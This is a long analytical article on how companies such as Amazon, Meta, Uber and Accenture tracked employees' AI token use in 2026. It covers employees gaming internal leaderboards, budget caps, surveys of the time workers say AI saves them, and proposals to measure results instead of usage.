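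At the end of May, Amazon closed Kirorank, a leaderboard based on activity on Kiro, its platform for software developers. Amazon said in its official announcement that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said the leaderboard was built with "good intentions" but had created extra costs, and that he asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

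Amazon also said that employees had created Kirorank as a beta project. Management may therefore not have designed the leaderboard that people gamed, though it did set the weekly target.

In June, *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) said that Amazon had scrapped its internal tracking of AI use, but the company seems to have scrapped only the ranking. On 27 October it published a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), which discusses how managers should use the figures they still collect.

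In the memo, Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and engineer, wrote that Amazon had sometimes relied on token use, adoption of AI tools or the number of code changes because long-term outcomes, the best measure, arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. He called these metrics "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. He said that finding no benefit from AI was not a failing, and that engineers in that position should document why and tell their managers.

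Terkowitz still urged engineers who hadn't yet brought AI into their daily work to do so as soon as possible. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Terkowitz also encouraged managers to look at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI use on their teams. He advised them to find out why the lightest users use so little and to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match their use.

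On a team of ten, this means managers watch about one person at each end. Everyone can meet a weekly target, but somebody is always in the bottom tenth, however much the team uses AI. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, asks whether an engineer who reports that AI didn't help will end up in the group that managers are watching. That seems likely, since people who find a tool unhelpful tend to use it less.

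### Meta's performance reviews and token counts

In 2025 Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation of their jobs the following year. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, wrote that the company was moving toward an "AI-native future" and wanted to recognise people who helped it get there faster. The expectation could substantially affect pay, because in January Meta had changed its review system to offer its best performers bonuses of about 200%, as Munis reports.

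Measuring "AI-driven impact" is better than counting log-ins, but it gives employees more credit for a result achieved with AI than for the same result achieved without it. An engineer who fixes a fault by hand in ten minutes has less AI-driven impact to report than a colleague who spends an hour getting an agent to fix it.

Meta's employees also had Claudeonomics, the leaderboard one of them built. It covered roughly 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, Roytburg reports. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, or 24 million a day, which is equivalent to more than 170 long novels daily. Agents must account for nearly all of this usage. Much of it could have been real work, but at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the month's total would have cost $60 million.

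Munis reports that some employees set agents running for hours to push up their totals. The employee who made the leaderboard took it down in April after The Information, a technology news site, wrote about it. Meta said it hadn't asked for this, and it still had an official dashboard of software engineers' token use.

In July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company. They allege that it used token dashboards, keystroke monitoring and other systems to decide which 8,000 people to dismiss, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that all 26 had taken protected medical or family leave, and that they allege the system was more likely to select people who had done so. Meta denies the allegations.

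The 26 cases can't establish this by themselves. A court would need to compare the layoff rates of people who took leave with those of similar people who didn't. But the complaint points to a flaw in raw token counts that is unrelated to gaming. An engineer who takes three months of leave in a six-month review period will use about half as many tokens as an equally keen colleague who takes no leave. If Meta used the counts, it could correct for this by dividing them by days worked.

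By September Meta had apparently stopped counting AI usage in performance reviews. Its new review guidance no longer refers to "usage of AI" and states that outcomes "can be supported by AI or other means", according to WIRED. The engineer who spent an hour on the ten-minute fault would therefore no longer have an advantage. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that engineers were also told that evaluations would no longer include token counts and adoption dashboards. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the update emphasised what had always been the case, which is hard to reconcile with the old wording. Some employees were relieved that they no longer had to use AI where it didn't make sense.

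A shortage of tokens and a large bill could have led Meta to change course even if all its staff's AI use had been productive, so the change doesn't prove that the old policy produced poor work. The Financial Times had reported in June that Google was limiting the AI tokens it supplied to Meta, which forced the company to reconsider how much its staff used. Parekh, in the technology newsletter instalment *AI*, quotes a press report about Meta's efforts to curb its AI spending.

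Meta no longer counts token use in employees' reviews, but it isn't trying to reduce their use of AI. It has been encouraging employees, without requiring them, to try Hatch, its unreleased AI agent. Hatch uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools, so token use at Meta could still rise.

### Log-ins at Accenture and a baseline at Shopify

In February 2026 the consultancy Accenture began recording how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. It told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership roles would require "regular adoption" of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), which cites an internal email seen by the Financial Times. The email called use of the tools "a visible input to talent discussions". That wording is weaker than a requirement, so a manager with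 excellent results and few log-ins may still have been able to argue for promotion.

Log-ins are about the easiest usage measure to satisfy, since a manager can just open a monitored tool such as AI Refinery and close it again. Accenture therefore learns little from them about who can actually use AI. The Decoder reported that some employees had already called the tools "broken slop generators".

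Fortune (2026) reported that Accenture planned to use the log-ins in its promotion decisions that summer. The February reports came too early to show whether anyone missed a promotion because of the log-ins.

Accenture's policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. The company could therefore do a comparison that few employers can, between monitored managers and exempt managers of the same rank, to see how AI use, working hours and client results changed in each group after February.

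Shopify, which makes software for online shops, stated its policy in general terms. Its chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff in an April 2025 memo that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". According to Osmonbekov, Lütke complained in September 2026 that some workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create extra work for the colleagues who have to review them.

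Lütke's complaint deserves some weight because he is criticising a side effect of something he asked for. It also shows how one person's use of AI may create work for others. If an employee generates a long document in five minutes and six colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what it means, the author looks efficient but the company has lost two hours.

### Uber's budget and the spending caps

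Uber ranked its teams by their total use of AI tools. It then spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in about four months, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton, "I'm back to the drawing board" (*Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*).

Uber may have exceeded its AI budget because the budget was too low, rather than because of the ranking. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. A company without a ranking could have made the same mistake. To separate the two causes, Uber would have to check whether its teams' spending jumped when the ranking began or when the new agents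 arrived.

Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, or $18,000 a year, for each AI coding tool. An engineer who uses two tools can spend twice that.

A cap prevents runaway bills, but like a target, it doesn't measure what the tokens achieve. An engineer whose AI use costs $3,000 a month and saves $20,000 would exceed the limit on a single tool, while a colleague who wastes $1,400 would not. Uber could deal with this by letting managers approve exceptions.

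*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta and the telephone company AT&T were also capping employees' AI use. Microsoft set budget limits for its engineers and told them that maximising AI use wasn't its goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. It had also reportedly begun cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and moving engineers to its own GitHub Copilot.

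Gergely found that the top five users on Microsoft's company-wide AI leaderboard included very senior engineers who had generally written little code in the past. Vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20. They may have been experimenting, or running agents during the meetings. Either way, the ranking was a poor guide to who was producing the most software.

Osmonbekov, citing the news site Axios, writes that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in one month. The company reportedly failed to limit employees' usage. This is the largest figure in these reports, but we can learn little about targets from it, because a company can fail to limit usage whether or not it rewards it.

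### Executives who say heavy use pays off

Amazon makes the most careful claim of good results. Terkowitz called token use and adoption flawed metrics, but wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expected this to continue for some time. He attributed the correlation partly to rising productivity on the teams that had embraced AI the most.

A rise in productivity is better evidence that AI helps than a high level of productivity, but the teams most eager to use AI may also have had the work best suited to it. A team maintaining an old payments system might gain less from the same number of tokens than one building a new service.

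It also matters which outputs Amazon means. If it means finished code changes, some correlation with token use is almost automatic, because agents use tokens to make them. Terkowitz himself listed the number of code changes among the flawed metrics. A link between token use and satisfied customers would be much more impressive.

His claim is some indirect evidence about gaming. If employees had used a large share of Amazon's tokens on pointless tasks, token counts should have stopped tracking output. So if the correlation is as strong as he says, either gaming was fairly limited or the people who did it were productive anyway.

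Measures of output can also miss the damage that careless AI use does. Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and its briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A count of code changes would include both the change that broke the website and the change that repaired it. The note doesn't show that the usage target caused the outages, and handwritten changes break websites too. To learn whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, Amazon would need to compare their failure rate with that of handwritten ones.

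Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. "It's like, this is easy money," he told Forbes. "Keep doing it. No limit."

If Bosworth's figures are right, the token spending on that engineer pays off. The engineer costs twice as much but produces at least five times as much, so each piece of work costs at most 40% of what it did before. But if someone spent just as much on tokens and became 50% more productive, each piece of work would cost a third more. Bosworth chose his best engineer as the example, and the same spending may not pay off for the next 1,000 people. It is also unclear how he measured productivity.

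Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in May that AI was "creating employees with superpowers" and that autonomous agents built about 10% of the company's committed code. This figure is closer to a measure of usage than of results, since it doesn't show whether passengers or drivers benefited. The same month, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to link such statistics to "25% more useful consumer features".

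Macdonald allowed that Uber might be shipping more, and said only that the link "is not there yet". Press accounts went further and treated his remark as a sign that AI was failing to pay off. A benefit that a company can't measure may still exist, but Macdonald was right that spending on it is harder to justify.

### BCG's account of tokenmaxxing as a leadership failure

David Martin, who leads the people and organisation practice at the consultancy BCG, blames managers for much of this. He told Rogelberg that senior leaders were struggling to explain their AI strategy, which made employees more fearful and left them unsure what they were meant to achieve. Many companies gave AI to all employees, whatever their job, and asked for little except that they use it often. Martin thinks tokenmaxxing has "probably run its course" now that companies have seen the bills.

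He draws on BCG's survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 66% said they had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time AI saved them, and half said they weren't using that time for more strategic work.

These figures support Martin's complaint about poor guidance, but they don't connect it to tokenmaxxing. The question was about saved time, not usage targets, and employees could lack guidance even at a company that doesn't track token use. BCG also sells strategy advice, so it has an interest in finding that companies lack a strategy. A better test would compare how much employees game similar ranking systems at companies where leaders have explained what AI is for and at companies where they haven't.

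Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, puts more weight on incentives. He told Roytburg that if employers tell people they will succeed by using more of a resource, "of course they'll use it more." But he also thinks usage targets try to solve a real problem, because most people won't try something new without an incentive. Clearer leadership might not have stopped the employee who gamed Kirorank after a poor review, since that person seems to have understood what the manager wanted.

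Martin is more persuasive when he argues that employees who fear losing their jobs keep useful AI techniques to themselves to stay ahead of their colleagues. Similarly, Neely writes that when adoption figures affect careers, people share bad news only in private. An employer with frightened staff could therefore have high usage figures and still not know where AI works.

### Gaming, working hours and the cases that make the news

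The evidence of gaming is strongest at Amazon, where several employees admitted it to 404 Media and Treadwell acknowledged the cost. One Microsoft engineer admitted something similar to Gergely. Other evidence is weaker. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that "some people" were using MeshClaw to raise their token counts, but the employee was describing colleagues, and it can be hard to tell why someone else is running an agent.

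Employees may have used AI as much to avoid ranking last as to rank first. The Microsoft engineer didn't care about reaching the leaderboard, but didn't want to be seen using too few tokens. One of the Amazon employees had also been criticised for low use. Claudeonomics listed only the top 250 of Meta's 85,000 workers, about 0.3%, so most had no realistic chance of appearing on it. If fear of ranking last did matter this much, closing a leaderboard removes only part of the pressure, and Amazon's advice to look into the lightest users could sustain the rest.

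Nobody has shown how common gaming was. If only 1% of Meta's workforce had done it, reporters could still have found stories among 850 people. That 1% could also have distorted the total, since they would account for 30% of all tokens if each used 30 times the company average.

The reports on these cases describe wasted tokens, unexpected bills and pressure to use AI, but none records longer working hours or includes before-and-after measurements of anyone's workday. They support the claim that usage targets can raise usage and costs without improving results, but they don't test the claim about overwork.

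The gaming that people described may not take much time either, because an agent can run a pointless task in the background. Longer hours are more likely when people use AI on unsuitable tasks to meet a target, or when they have to review what their colleagues generated. The "slop grenades" Lütke described are the closest example, but he didn't say whether Shopify's reviewers stayed late or did less other work.

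A company is also more likely to get press coverage if its budget runs out in four months or an employee cheats a leaderboard for fun. A regional insurer that asked its staff to try AI once a week, saw modest benefits and quietly dropped the target after a year would probably get none. Several of the articles about Amazon and Accenture also retell the same Financial Times reports, so there are fewer independent sources than articles.

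The favourable accounts are also biased. Amazon sells AI services, and Terkowitz introduced his memo as a possible model for the company's customers. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, whose rising valuation accounted for nearly half of Amazon's profits in a recent quarter, according to Roytburg. Meta is developing its own agent. These companies have more reason than most employers to want AI use to look productive, and they have more engineers whose work suits AI.

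## What workers say about AI's promised time savings

Surveys include ordinary employees, whom the reporting on Amazon and Meta mostly leaves out. In 2026, most surveyed workers who used AI at work said it saved them time. Few said their employers expected less of them as a result, and managers reported more time saved than their staff did.

### How much time people say they save

The largest of these surveys is Northeastern University's, which ran online from 21 June to 11 August. Lazer and colleagues surveyed 20,275 people with some kind of work and counted the 45% who use AI for work at least once a month as AI users. Nearly three quarters of those users said AI saved them an hour or more a week. But the 9% of workers who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

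An average doesn't show how unevenly time savings are spread. Suppose 100 workers save an average of just under 1.8 hours a week. If nine of them save ten hours each, or 90 hours in total, the other 91 save less than 90 hours between them. The average is far too low for the nine and too high for most of the rest.

Education seems to matter mainly because it affects who uses AI. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% save at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of high school graduates. But 74% of the graduate group use AI monthly, compared with 30% of the high school group. The gap is much smaller among users alone, where about 80% and 67% save an hour. *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026), the October report on the American Job Quality Study, also describes regular users who work faster and benefits that are unevenly spread.

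Lazer and colleagues found that 83% of AI users whose employers formally trained them save an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without such training. Training may well help, but employers are also more likely to train people whose work suits AI. In information and technology, 74% of workers save an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs.

In a March survey, the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

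| Answer | Share of last week's AI users |
|---|---|
| AI required extra time | 3% |
| No time saved | 10% |
| Less than one hour saved | 25% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| More than four hours | 15% |

About 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of the 11 job tasks on the bureau's list. Of those, 70% had used it in the past week, and 61% of these recent users saved at least an hour. Multiplying the three shares, about 23% of all workers saved an hour or more that week. Northeastern's figure is 33%, but its survey came several months later and didn't depend on whether someone had used AI in one particular week.

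A weakness of the bureau's question, and of most estimates of time saved, is the assumption that people would have done the same work without AI. If an analyst uses a chatbot to produce a 30-page market review that nobody would have written by hand, she can truthfully answer that it saved her two days. But her week was no shorter, and may have been longer if she had to read the review.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on nationally representative American surveys, estimates a smaller saving of 2.1% of all working hours in August 2026. That is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, or roughly two hours for each of the 40.5% who use generative AI. Workers spent 5.3% of their hours using it, so an hour of use saved about 24 minutes.

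### "Botsitting"

Companies that sell workplace software tend to report much larger time savings, and also much larger drawbacks. The best-known example is a survey by Glean, which sells AI tools to employers. According to Glean's *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week*, the survey covered 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, and the rest were split equally between Britain and Australia. They answered between December 2025 and January 2026, so the June headlines described experiences from half a year earlier.

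Eberly reports in *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired* that these workers also spent an average of 6.4 hours a week "botsitting". The word covers giving an AI tool background information, reviewing its output, correcting its errors and working across systems that don't connect. Rebecca Hinds, who heads Glean's research institute, called the work "often tedious" and "exhausting".

It is unclear whether people had already subtracted this time when they estimated their savings. The net saving is the full 11 hours a week if they had, and 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4) if they hadn't. Paul Leonardi, a technology management professor who worked on the study, thinks most people "don't realize the amount of time that they're spending" on the tools, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* reflects the same view, describing more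 than half of the saved time as coming back in another form.

Even on that view, AI saves people more time than it takes. ITPro's headline, *'Botsitting' is destroying productivity as workers spend nearly a full day*, is therefore misleading. TechRadar's *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* summarized Hale (2026) more accurately by describing productivity as "lost", but a reader could still think that AI took more time than it saved.

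Some botsitting is also a normal part of getting help. A manager who asks a junior colleague to draft a contract has to explain what the client wants and read the draft afterwards, and not all of that time is wasted. Glean's figure would be more useful if it separated the time people spend correcting mistakes from the time they spend explaining the task.

In its press release, Glean blames the lost time on a lack of context, which its product is meant to provide, so the company has a commercial interest in the distinction.

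Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* gives some reason to doubt that heavy correction is typical. Workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with minor revisions, and the researchers found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved. But light editing can follow a lot of checking or none. A lawyer might spend 40 minutes comparing an AI summary with the original contract and then change one date, or she might change nothing because she didn't check.

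Some workers also have to correct their colleagues' AI-assisted work. In October, the time-tracking company Hubstaff paid the polling firm Pollfish to survey 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 53% of those who used AI received, at least once a month, AI-assisted work from colleagues that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work. These shares are surprisingly close, since someone who gets one bad document a month shouldn't need an hour every week to fix it. Many respondents probably included time spent reading colleagues' AI output that turned out to be fine.

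### Who gets the saved time

Hubstaff's poll is the closest in time to ActivTrak's October release. About 79% of respondents, some 840 people, used AI for work. Of those users, 46% said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, while 5% said expectations had fallen. The rest presumably saw no change or weren't sure.

Pollfish also asked what people did with the time they saved. The most common answer, at 39%, was that they finished work earlier. Another 26% used it for additional tasks, and 15% said little had changed. This result and the finding on expectations can both be true, because an employee whose manager adds one report a week can still finish earlier than before if AI saves enough time on the others.

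"Finished work earlier" may not mean going home earlier, either. Someone who completes a presentation at two instead of four has finished that work earlier, even if she keeps working until half past five. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, few of the workers who saved time took longer breaks or more leisure. Hubstaff's result would be easier to interpret if Pollfish had asked when people stopped working for the day.

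Jared Brown is chief executive of Hubstaff, whose software helps employers see how employees spend their hours. He concluded that AI gives time back to individuals but that "most organizations aren't capturing it as capacity." That is a complaint from an employer's point of view, since for employees the benefit is the time their organisation fails to capture.

Employers seem to capture more of the time AI saves where its use is widespread. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more of them since AI became available. Among those who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

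This is some of the most relevant survey evidence on usage targets, because a successful target would turn the second kind of workplace into the first. But it doesn't show that a target would raise expectations by 41 points. Demanding employers may be more likely to push AI, and the workplaces where almost everyone uses it are probably concentrated in a few fast-moving industries. Only 11% of the workers surveyed said they were in such a workplace.

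Workers also report that managers use AI to justify extra work. Allwork.Space's *31% of workers say AI added tasks instead of saving time* (2026) describes a survey published in February in which about 60% of workers said managers expect or require them to use AI. Nearly half said leaders refer directly to AI when they assign additional responsibilities.

I would expect visibility to matter a good deal here.

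An employee who answers emails faster can keep the time she saves because nobody sees it, but one who delivers a weekly report on Monday instead of Wednesday shows her manager she has two days free. Tracking AI use makes savings more visible, since a manager who sees that an employee uses AI all day may assume she has room for more work.

Zoom's survey has the most positive findings about who benefits. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 1,047 American knowledge workers for it between 17 February and 3 March. Fortune covered the survey in March in *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes*, where Royle (2026) wrote that people were spending their saved time on "a real break, not more work". Fortune ran almost the same article again on 6 December as *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026), so readers could easily take the survey for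 new research.

Among those who already used AI at work, 76% said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day, and 43% said an hour or more. But the claim about breaks is based on a hypothetical question in Zoom's report, where 80% of AI users said they "would use" the time for a dedicated lunch break. The errands and exercise are things remote workers do at lunch at least once a week, whether or not AI saved them time. And 75% of all respondents still ate at their desks at least once a week.

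If some people really do take longer lunches, that would be compatible with ActivTrak's long workdays, since workday span includes breaks.

Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, doubts that employers will formally give workers back the time AI saves. He told Fortune that labour costs are rising and firms can't charge customers more, so "you have to get more out of people". His argument applies best to firms with more work waiting. A firm with no extra customers may instead decide it needs fewer staff.

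### How people can save time and feel no relief

Suppose a marketing assistant works 40 hours a week. AI cuts the time she spends on first drafts from 15 hours to nine, so she tells a pollster that it saves her six hours. But she now spends two hours checking the drafts and an hour and a half fixing a colleague's AI-written copy. Her manager also gives her a newsletter that takes three and a half hours. Her week grows to 41 hours, even though her answer to the pollster is true.

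A worker who is given an extra task because she uses AI, such as a newsletter, may no longer think of it as extra after a few months. Allwork.Space reports that fewer than half of workers believe they could keep up their current pace without AI. The others measure the time AI saves against a workload they might never have been given without it.

Faster work at one stage can also create a queue at the next. If a chemist uses AI to come up with ten promising compounds a week instead of three, but her laboratory can test only two, her backlog grows by eight a week instead of one.

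AI may also make the remaining hours harder by taking over dull tasks, such as drafting routine emails, that give people a rest between difficult decisions. BCG's *AI reshaping jobs faster than companies reshaping work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 workers in 14 markets, found that 47% spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. Two thirds of regular AI users said AI had improved their job satisfaction, while 41% reported a greater cognitive load.

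BCG calls this a "joy paradox", in which AI makes work better and harder at once. Many people may experience only one or the other. If both percentages describe regular users, as few as 8% of them could have given both answers (67 plus 41, minus 100). BCG could settle this by publishing how many did.

### Why bosses and staff answer differently

In a TechRadar headline of 2 December, Cawley wrote that bosses say AI has shortened their working day but "most normal workers" don't agree. The bosses' claim appears to come from an April survey by Nielsen for monday.com, which sells work-management software. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) describes the sample as 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees.

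Nielsen questioned bosses but no ordinary workers, so its survey can't show that workers disagree. Fewer than half of the bosses in all four countries reported a shorter day: 43% in Britain, 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France.

In *AI has cut daily working time, say 43 per cent of UK bosses*, Ingham (2026) also reports that 60% of British bosses spent less time on administrative tasks, but 44% spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their teams' output, and 55% said finding and testing worthwhile uses of AI took more effort than it saved. The last figure may partly reflect the initial effort of adopting AI. A manager who spends 20 hours finding a use that saves an hour a week needs 20 weeks to recover that time.

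BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) provides a better comparison because BCG asked people at every level the same question. In it, 60% of leaders who use AI regularly said they save at least a workday a week, compared with 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees, by which BCG means office staff who manage nobody.

The type of work seems to matter about as much as rank. Among frontline employees in marketing, 60% save a workday a week, the same share as among leaders. Among those in IT, 53% do, slightly more than among managers. Much of the gap between leaders and frontline employees may therefore arise because leaders spend their days on emails, summaries and presentations, which AI handles well.

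BambooHR's *Redesigning Work* reports that vice-presidents and top executives also spend nearly twice as much time using AI each day as employees who don't manage anyone. If an hour of use saves everyone the same amount of time, these leaders could truthfully report saving nearly twice as much.

Control over working hours probably explains some of the difference in how long people say their workdays are. A director who finishes at four can leave, but a customer-service agent who clears her cases by four is given more because her shift runs until half past five.

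Bosses may also be judging their own projects. Ingham reports that 94% of the British respondents had been given an AI pilot to lead, and people find it hard to tell a pollster that their own project wastes time. Expectations were high before most of these pilots began. The software company Workday commissioned a poll of 500 business leaders and 700 workers at large British organisations. Leaders thought AI could save them 4.4 hours a day, while workers thought it could save them 2.9, according to Fortune (2024). Both estimates now look far too high for the average user.

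Staff have their own reasons to exaggerate, at least to their managers. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported in November that employees overstate how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. In monday.com's survey, 87% of British bosses said effective prompting had become a key part of appraisals. An employee who says AI doesn't help may therefore seem bad at using it. Bosses could end up overestimating how much AI helps their teams, even if everyone answers anonymous surveys honestly.

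### How far to trust the numbers

Comparisons between surveys are difficult because "AI user" means something different in almost every one.

| Source | People surveyed | Who counts as an AI user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard University | American workers aged 18 to 64 | has used generative AI for work | 40.5% |
| Lazer and colleagues | American workers | uses AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
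| U.S. Census Bureau | American workers | has used AI for any of 11 job tasks | 55% |
| EconoTimes, on Hubstaff's poll | full-time American workers in computer-based jobs | uses AI for work | 79% |
| Eberly, on Glean's survey | full-time computer-based workers in three countries | uses AI at work | 87% |

A loose definition of an AI user includes occasional users, who save little time. In a February survey of 23,717 American employees by the polling company Gallup, half used AI at least a few times a year, but only 28% used it a few times a week or more and 13% used it daily, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. An employer would learn little about daily users' savings from an average for everyone who used AI at least a few times a year.

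Surveys can also appear to disagree because their percentages are based on different groups. Hubstaff's poll found that 76% of people who saved time saved at least an hour a week. The Census Bureau's figure is 61%, but it includes people who saved no time. Among the bureau's respondents who did save time, about 71% saved an hour or more, which is close to Hubstaff's result.

Zoom's figures are harder to reconcile with the bureau's. In Zoom's survey, 76% of AI users reported saving at least 30 minutes a day, which is two and a half hours over a five-day week. Only 30% of the bureau's users reported saving three hours or more a week. Zoom surveyed knowledge workers, who probably do save more, but asking about a typical day may also inflate the answer. Someone who saved half an hour one day may not consider whether she also saved it on the other four.

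Headlines can also misdescribe who answered a survey. Workday (2026) announced in May that British "employees" spend nearly a full day each week managing disconnected AI tools. Its sample was weighted toward directors and more senior people, all of whom used AI in their own jobs. The finding may be right, but it mostly describes senior staff, who choose the tools.

Commercial sponsors choose the questions in their surveys, though the answers aren't necessarily false. Zoom asked whether AI meeting tools could help people skip lunchtime meetings, and Glean counted the time people spend supplying context. The most independent estimates, from Harvard and the Census Bureau, are among the lowest. For an employer who wants a rough planning figure, Harvard's two hours a week per user is a better starting point than Glean's 11.

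Even that figure depends on people's estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, and those estimates can be badly wrong. After METR's first trial, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. Northeastern's respondents also came from an online panel that wasn't a random sample, and Hubstaff didn't weight its results to match the workforce. These two problems probably don't reverse the finding that most users think AI saves them time, but they make small differences between groups unreliable.

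None of the 2026 surveys reports whether people with AI usage targets work longer than similar people without them, which is the most useful missing figure on targets. Pollsters could ask people whether their employer sets a target for AI use, what time they stopped work yesterday, and how much their workload has changed. The existing surveys cover parts of this.

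## Proposals for measuring results instead of usage

Most critics of AI usage targets in 2026 told employers to measure results instead. They said much less about which results to measure, or how an employer could tell whether AI had produced them. ActivTrak, which sells software for measuring AI's effect on work, has published some of the most detailed advice.

### ActivTrak's advice

Mauch wanted AI usage to lead to gains that employers can measure, but in the remarks Sugue quotes, she doesn't say how to measure them. An employer could follow her advice using only ActivTrak's figures for productive time, without counting any finished work.

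Two days before the October release, ActivTrak's chief technology officer, Matt Finlayson, criticised tokenmaxxing leaderboards in a TechRadar article, *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics* (2026). A vanity metric is a number that looks impressive but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

Finlayson is more specific in an interview, *Productivity Optimization in the AI Era*. He compares judging employees by how many tokens they use to judging racing drivers by how much fuel they use. For customer support, he would look at cases resolved, how efficiently staff resolve them, and customer satisfaction. For engineering, he would look at development time, the efficiency of code review, and the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

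His measures for support are better than his measures for engineering. Customer satisfaction is a result, but an AI agent can produce dozens of pull requests whether or not anyone needs them. Terkowitz listed the number of code changes among the flawed metrics at Amazon for similar reasons.

Finlayson also says that people who use AI heavily often work longer hours, partly because they are still learning, and he suspects this is temporary. To find out, an employer would have to record hours as well as results.

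ActivTrak's *Measuring AI Impact on Business Productivity*, a guide for employers, sets out a plan for following this advice. The employer picks a process with a countable output, such as resolving support cases, and records how it works now. The employer then tracks where staff use AI and checks whether speed, quality, rework and wellbeing have changed. The guide warns that correcting a first draft can take up the time AI saved in producing it.

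The plan's timetable is its weakest part. It allows one week for the baseline, one for finding out who uses AI, one for linking that use to changes in the work, and one for decisions. The plan also has no comparison group, so a quiet week or a new manager could look like an effect of AI. Thirty days is too short for some of the guide's examples. A finance team that reconciles its bills monthly would do so only once, leaving nothing to compare.

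### Counting output instead of tokens

Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Fortune (2026) that companies should try ranking people by "how much output they're actually producing" instead of by the tokens they use. This would benefit Cognition if output meant code, because Devin writes code quickly.

Counts of code can overstate or understate AI's effect. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) found that developers who used AI often reported more commits (saved changes to code) and more closed work items, but little improvement in the share of tests their code passed. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), a study of three teams at an IT consultancy, AI had no apparent effect on the number of lines of code, but the teams completed 59.1% more planned work. They measured that work in story points, which are usually a team's own estimates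 of effort, so generous estimates may explain part of the rise.

The best data on tokens and output come from *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a five-week study of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used at least 39 times as many tokens in a heavy week of AI use as in a light one.

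Counting commits also leaves out much of what people do with AI. In a separate JetBrains survey, technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of the evaluations they gave. Some software vendors divide a company's token costs by its completed pull requests and call the result a return on investment. That measure counts no output from an engineer who spends a week using an agent to find out that a project isn't worth building.

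Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spending "at most for resource accounting". JetBrains had no AI usage target, so its engineers had little reason to inflate their token counts. Token counts could be an even poorer measure of output at a company with a leaderboard.

Bosworth, who called his best engineer's token spending "easy money", has since told Meta's staff that token usage alone is "not a measure of impact of any kind", according to Dev Interrupted's *Whether tokenmaxxing or tokenminimizing, you’re measuring the wrong thing*. The newsletter prefers measures such as rework and the share of code changes that fail.

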